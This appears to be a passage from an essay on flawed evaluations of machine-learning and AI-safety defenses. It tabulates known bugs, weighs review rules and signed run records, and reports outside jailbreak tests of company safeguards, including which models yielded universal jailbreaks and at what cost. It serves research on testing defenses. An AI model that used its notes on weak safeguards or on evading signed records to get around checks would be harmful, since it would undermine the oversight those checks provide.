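| Sabre, later versions | Components missing from the paper | Frozen code with a change log | An hour for the authors | Inferred |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic ruined the gradient | Control at an impossible limit, then line review | Minutes, then hours | Shown |
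| Defense by Sarkar and colleagues | Network statistics changed during the attack | Planted adversarial example | At most about 8 days on one graphics processor | Shown |
| EMPIR | Attack moved away from the wrong label | Line review | Hours | Inferred |
| Altered-speech detector | Suspected bug in an unreleased attack | Second implementation | Days | Shown |
| Diffusion purification | Recalculated gradients didn't match the original run | Control with a known gradient for one image | About an hour | Shown |
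| RepNoise | Conclusion rested on one order of the data | Repeated runs | 5 fine-tuning runs instead of 1 | Shown |
| RepNoise | Attack trained partly on padding | Line review | Hours | Inferred |
| TAR | Library ignored the random seeds | Comparing the data order across repeated runs | Minutes | Inferred |
| TAR, first version | Data to keep contained data to forget | No rule catches this reliably | Unknown | Inferred |
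| Agent harness audited by Shaw | 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent | Planted string in every attack | An hour | Inferred |
| Attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* | Changes exceeded the limit | Script that measures every change | Minutes | Shown |
| Twelve language-model defenses | Weak original attacks, no known bug | Independent attack | Over 500 participants, plus computing | Shown |

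Controls with known answers find the most faults for the least work. They expose six of the thirteen faults in the first thirteen rows, usually within about an hour. They are not enough on their own, because EMPIR's faulty evaluation passed the planted-example test. The last row is a different kind of failure that code review would not have revealed.

TAR's mixed data exposes a gap in the rules, because the attack and the scoring code could both have been correct. Asking the questions in a second prompt format revealed part of the problem, and searching for text shared by both datasets might have found the cause. Reviewers could add either check to the list, but the next unusual fault would probably be somewhere else.

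The table also makes the rules look more effective than they are, because it includes only known bugs, and rules chosen to catch those will do worse on unknown ones. A fairer test would apply the rules to new submissions and record how many published scores changed.

### Objections

Conferences are already short of reviewers. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026 (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). But only papers whose main claim is about safety or robustness would need the extra review, and only once they are close to acceptance. If a conference had 75 such papers and each took four hours, the total would be 300 hours. That would take 20 to 30 people if each worked the 10 to 15 hours that USENIX Security asks of its artifact reviewers. The authors would do most of the other work.

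Repeated attacks also take computing time, which matters when one run means fine-tuning a large model. Bad defenses need the fewest runs because researchers can stop at the first clearly successful attack. Only a defense that keeps withstanding the attacks needs all 14 runs, and those runs provide stronger evidence that it works. For very computationally demanding attacks, a reasonable compromise would be to do five runs and state what five runs can show.

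Some artifacts are too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably extracts weapons instructions. Deciding which parts to withhold takes judgment, but reviewers can still see what is withheld. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a plan to give authorized reviewers controlled access to retained evidence while keeping working attacks private. The plan also includes checking the benchmark's automated judges against human labels and measuring their errors at each release. Controlled access means fewer people read the code, and many of the known defects were found only because outsiders could download it.

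The objection from small groups is harder to answer, because a doctoral student can't pay for a second implementation and a team of attackers the way a large company can. AI agents reduce the cost of the implementation more than the cost of the attacks. If attackers choose their own targets, they will choose famous defenses, and the new badge could go mostly to papers from famous laboratories. Conferences could instead organize the attacks and assign them to papers by lottery. The random sample would also give a failure rate that doesn't depend on which papers looked suspicious.

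Stricter rules might also drive more people away from defense research, which Zhang already considers neglected. Applying the same rules to attack papers would help. Zhang argues that researchers often test attacks under favorable conditions, and the attack that exceeded its limit would have failed a simple control.

Reviewers may use an AI system for the line-by-line review, and two such systems can miss the same defects. If each of two reviewers misses half of all defects, together they miss a quarter when their mistakes are independent, but half when they miss the same ones. Fang and colleagues used models from three companies to plan, write and check their attacks, though they didn't measure whether this made the errors more independent. The GPT-5-based checker in *To Err Is Human* looked for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers, but a paper can be free of mistakes while its attack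 code is broken. A conference could test its AI reviewers by planting known bugs, such as a missing gradient or a skipped attack, in copies of old evaluations and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Signed records of what ran

Keita and Homan instead propose that conferences require *nonrepudiable* results, meaning that a tamper-evident record ties a paper's numbers to a computation that actually ran, and the authors can't later alter or deny that record.

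To use the tool K-Veritas, the author adds a short prefix to the command that starts an experiment. While the experiment runs, the tool records what the program prints and measures processor and graphics card use every second. It also computes a hash of each source file before and after the run, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. At the end, it reduces the record to one 64-character fingerprint and sends that to an outside service, which signs it with a key that the author never has. The service doesn't see the data or the results. It also registers each run when it ends, including failed ones, so the record shows how many runs the author kept.

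Write R for the true record, R* for a record that someone presents, and σ* for the signature on it. The requirement is

Pr[ Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding a different record with the same fingerprint. Both are practically zero, so a false record passes only if someone gets around the recording itself. Keita and Homan note that an author could do this by running experiments outside the tool, modifying the operating system, or stealing the signing key. They answer that faking a result, which today takes only a text editor, would then take real computing or technical skill.

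The proposal mainly targets invented and selectively reported numbers, but most documented failures of defenses are honest mistakes. Sabre's faulty evaluation and RepNoise's attack on padding would both have received valid signatures. The first limitation Keita and Homan list is that verifying an experiment's numbers does not fix a bad design.

Signed records would still support two of the seven rules. They would establish which version of the code produced each number, a question that was in dispute for months with Sabre. They would also show whether "the worst of 14 runs" really came from 14 runs, though not whether the authors ran others in secret. Keita and Homan expect a mandatory system to take three to eight years, starting with a voluntary badge. To address the concern that a single signing service would have too much power over what counts as science, they propose using several independent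 services and treating the signature as advice to reviewers.

### Safeguards that companies don't release

For many of the most widely used safeguards, the company describes the method and reports a test but keeps the code private, so outsiders can't review it or fix a bug and rerun the test.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a test of an Anthropic safeguard. Participants used the protected model's API to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on all eight harmful requests in a set. A language model graded each answer against a rubric. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards.

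The comparison with an unprotected model is a useful positive control. People also attacked the complete system, so they could have run into a bug that nobody had described. But the company chose the requests and the pass mark, and an answer that scores 45% of the baseline counts as a failed attack. The measure of effort excludes users whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they may not have been attacking. This could also exclude attackers who had learned to avoid the classifiers.

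Outsiders can run such tests without the company's help. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' models for the research group FAR.AI in July 2026. They combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

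| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The failures are strong evidence, and finding them required no source code. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is weaker evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so at that rate some 300,000 combinations would still work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the twelve defenses they tested. Timm and colleagues themselves present their test as a minimum standard that can show poor security but can't prove good security.

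An outside test like this can't show why a safeguard fails, because only the company can check the code for errors. Four of the seven rules still apply without public code: controls, repeated runs, limited wording and independent attack. The company could let a few outside reviewers read the scoring code and the filter on its own premises. It could also publish a signed fingerprint of the version they tested, so customers would know whether the safeguard had changed since. Keita and Homan suggest that companies use a minimal signed record that omits details of their hardware and models.

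Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits will help with code defects only if the auditors can read the relevant code and run their own attacks. An auditor who only checks that a company ran the tests it promised would have passed an evaluation like RepNoise's, where the tests ran exactly as the developers had set them up.

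A yearly audit may also miss changes between versions. Using expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.
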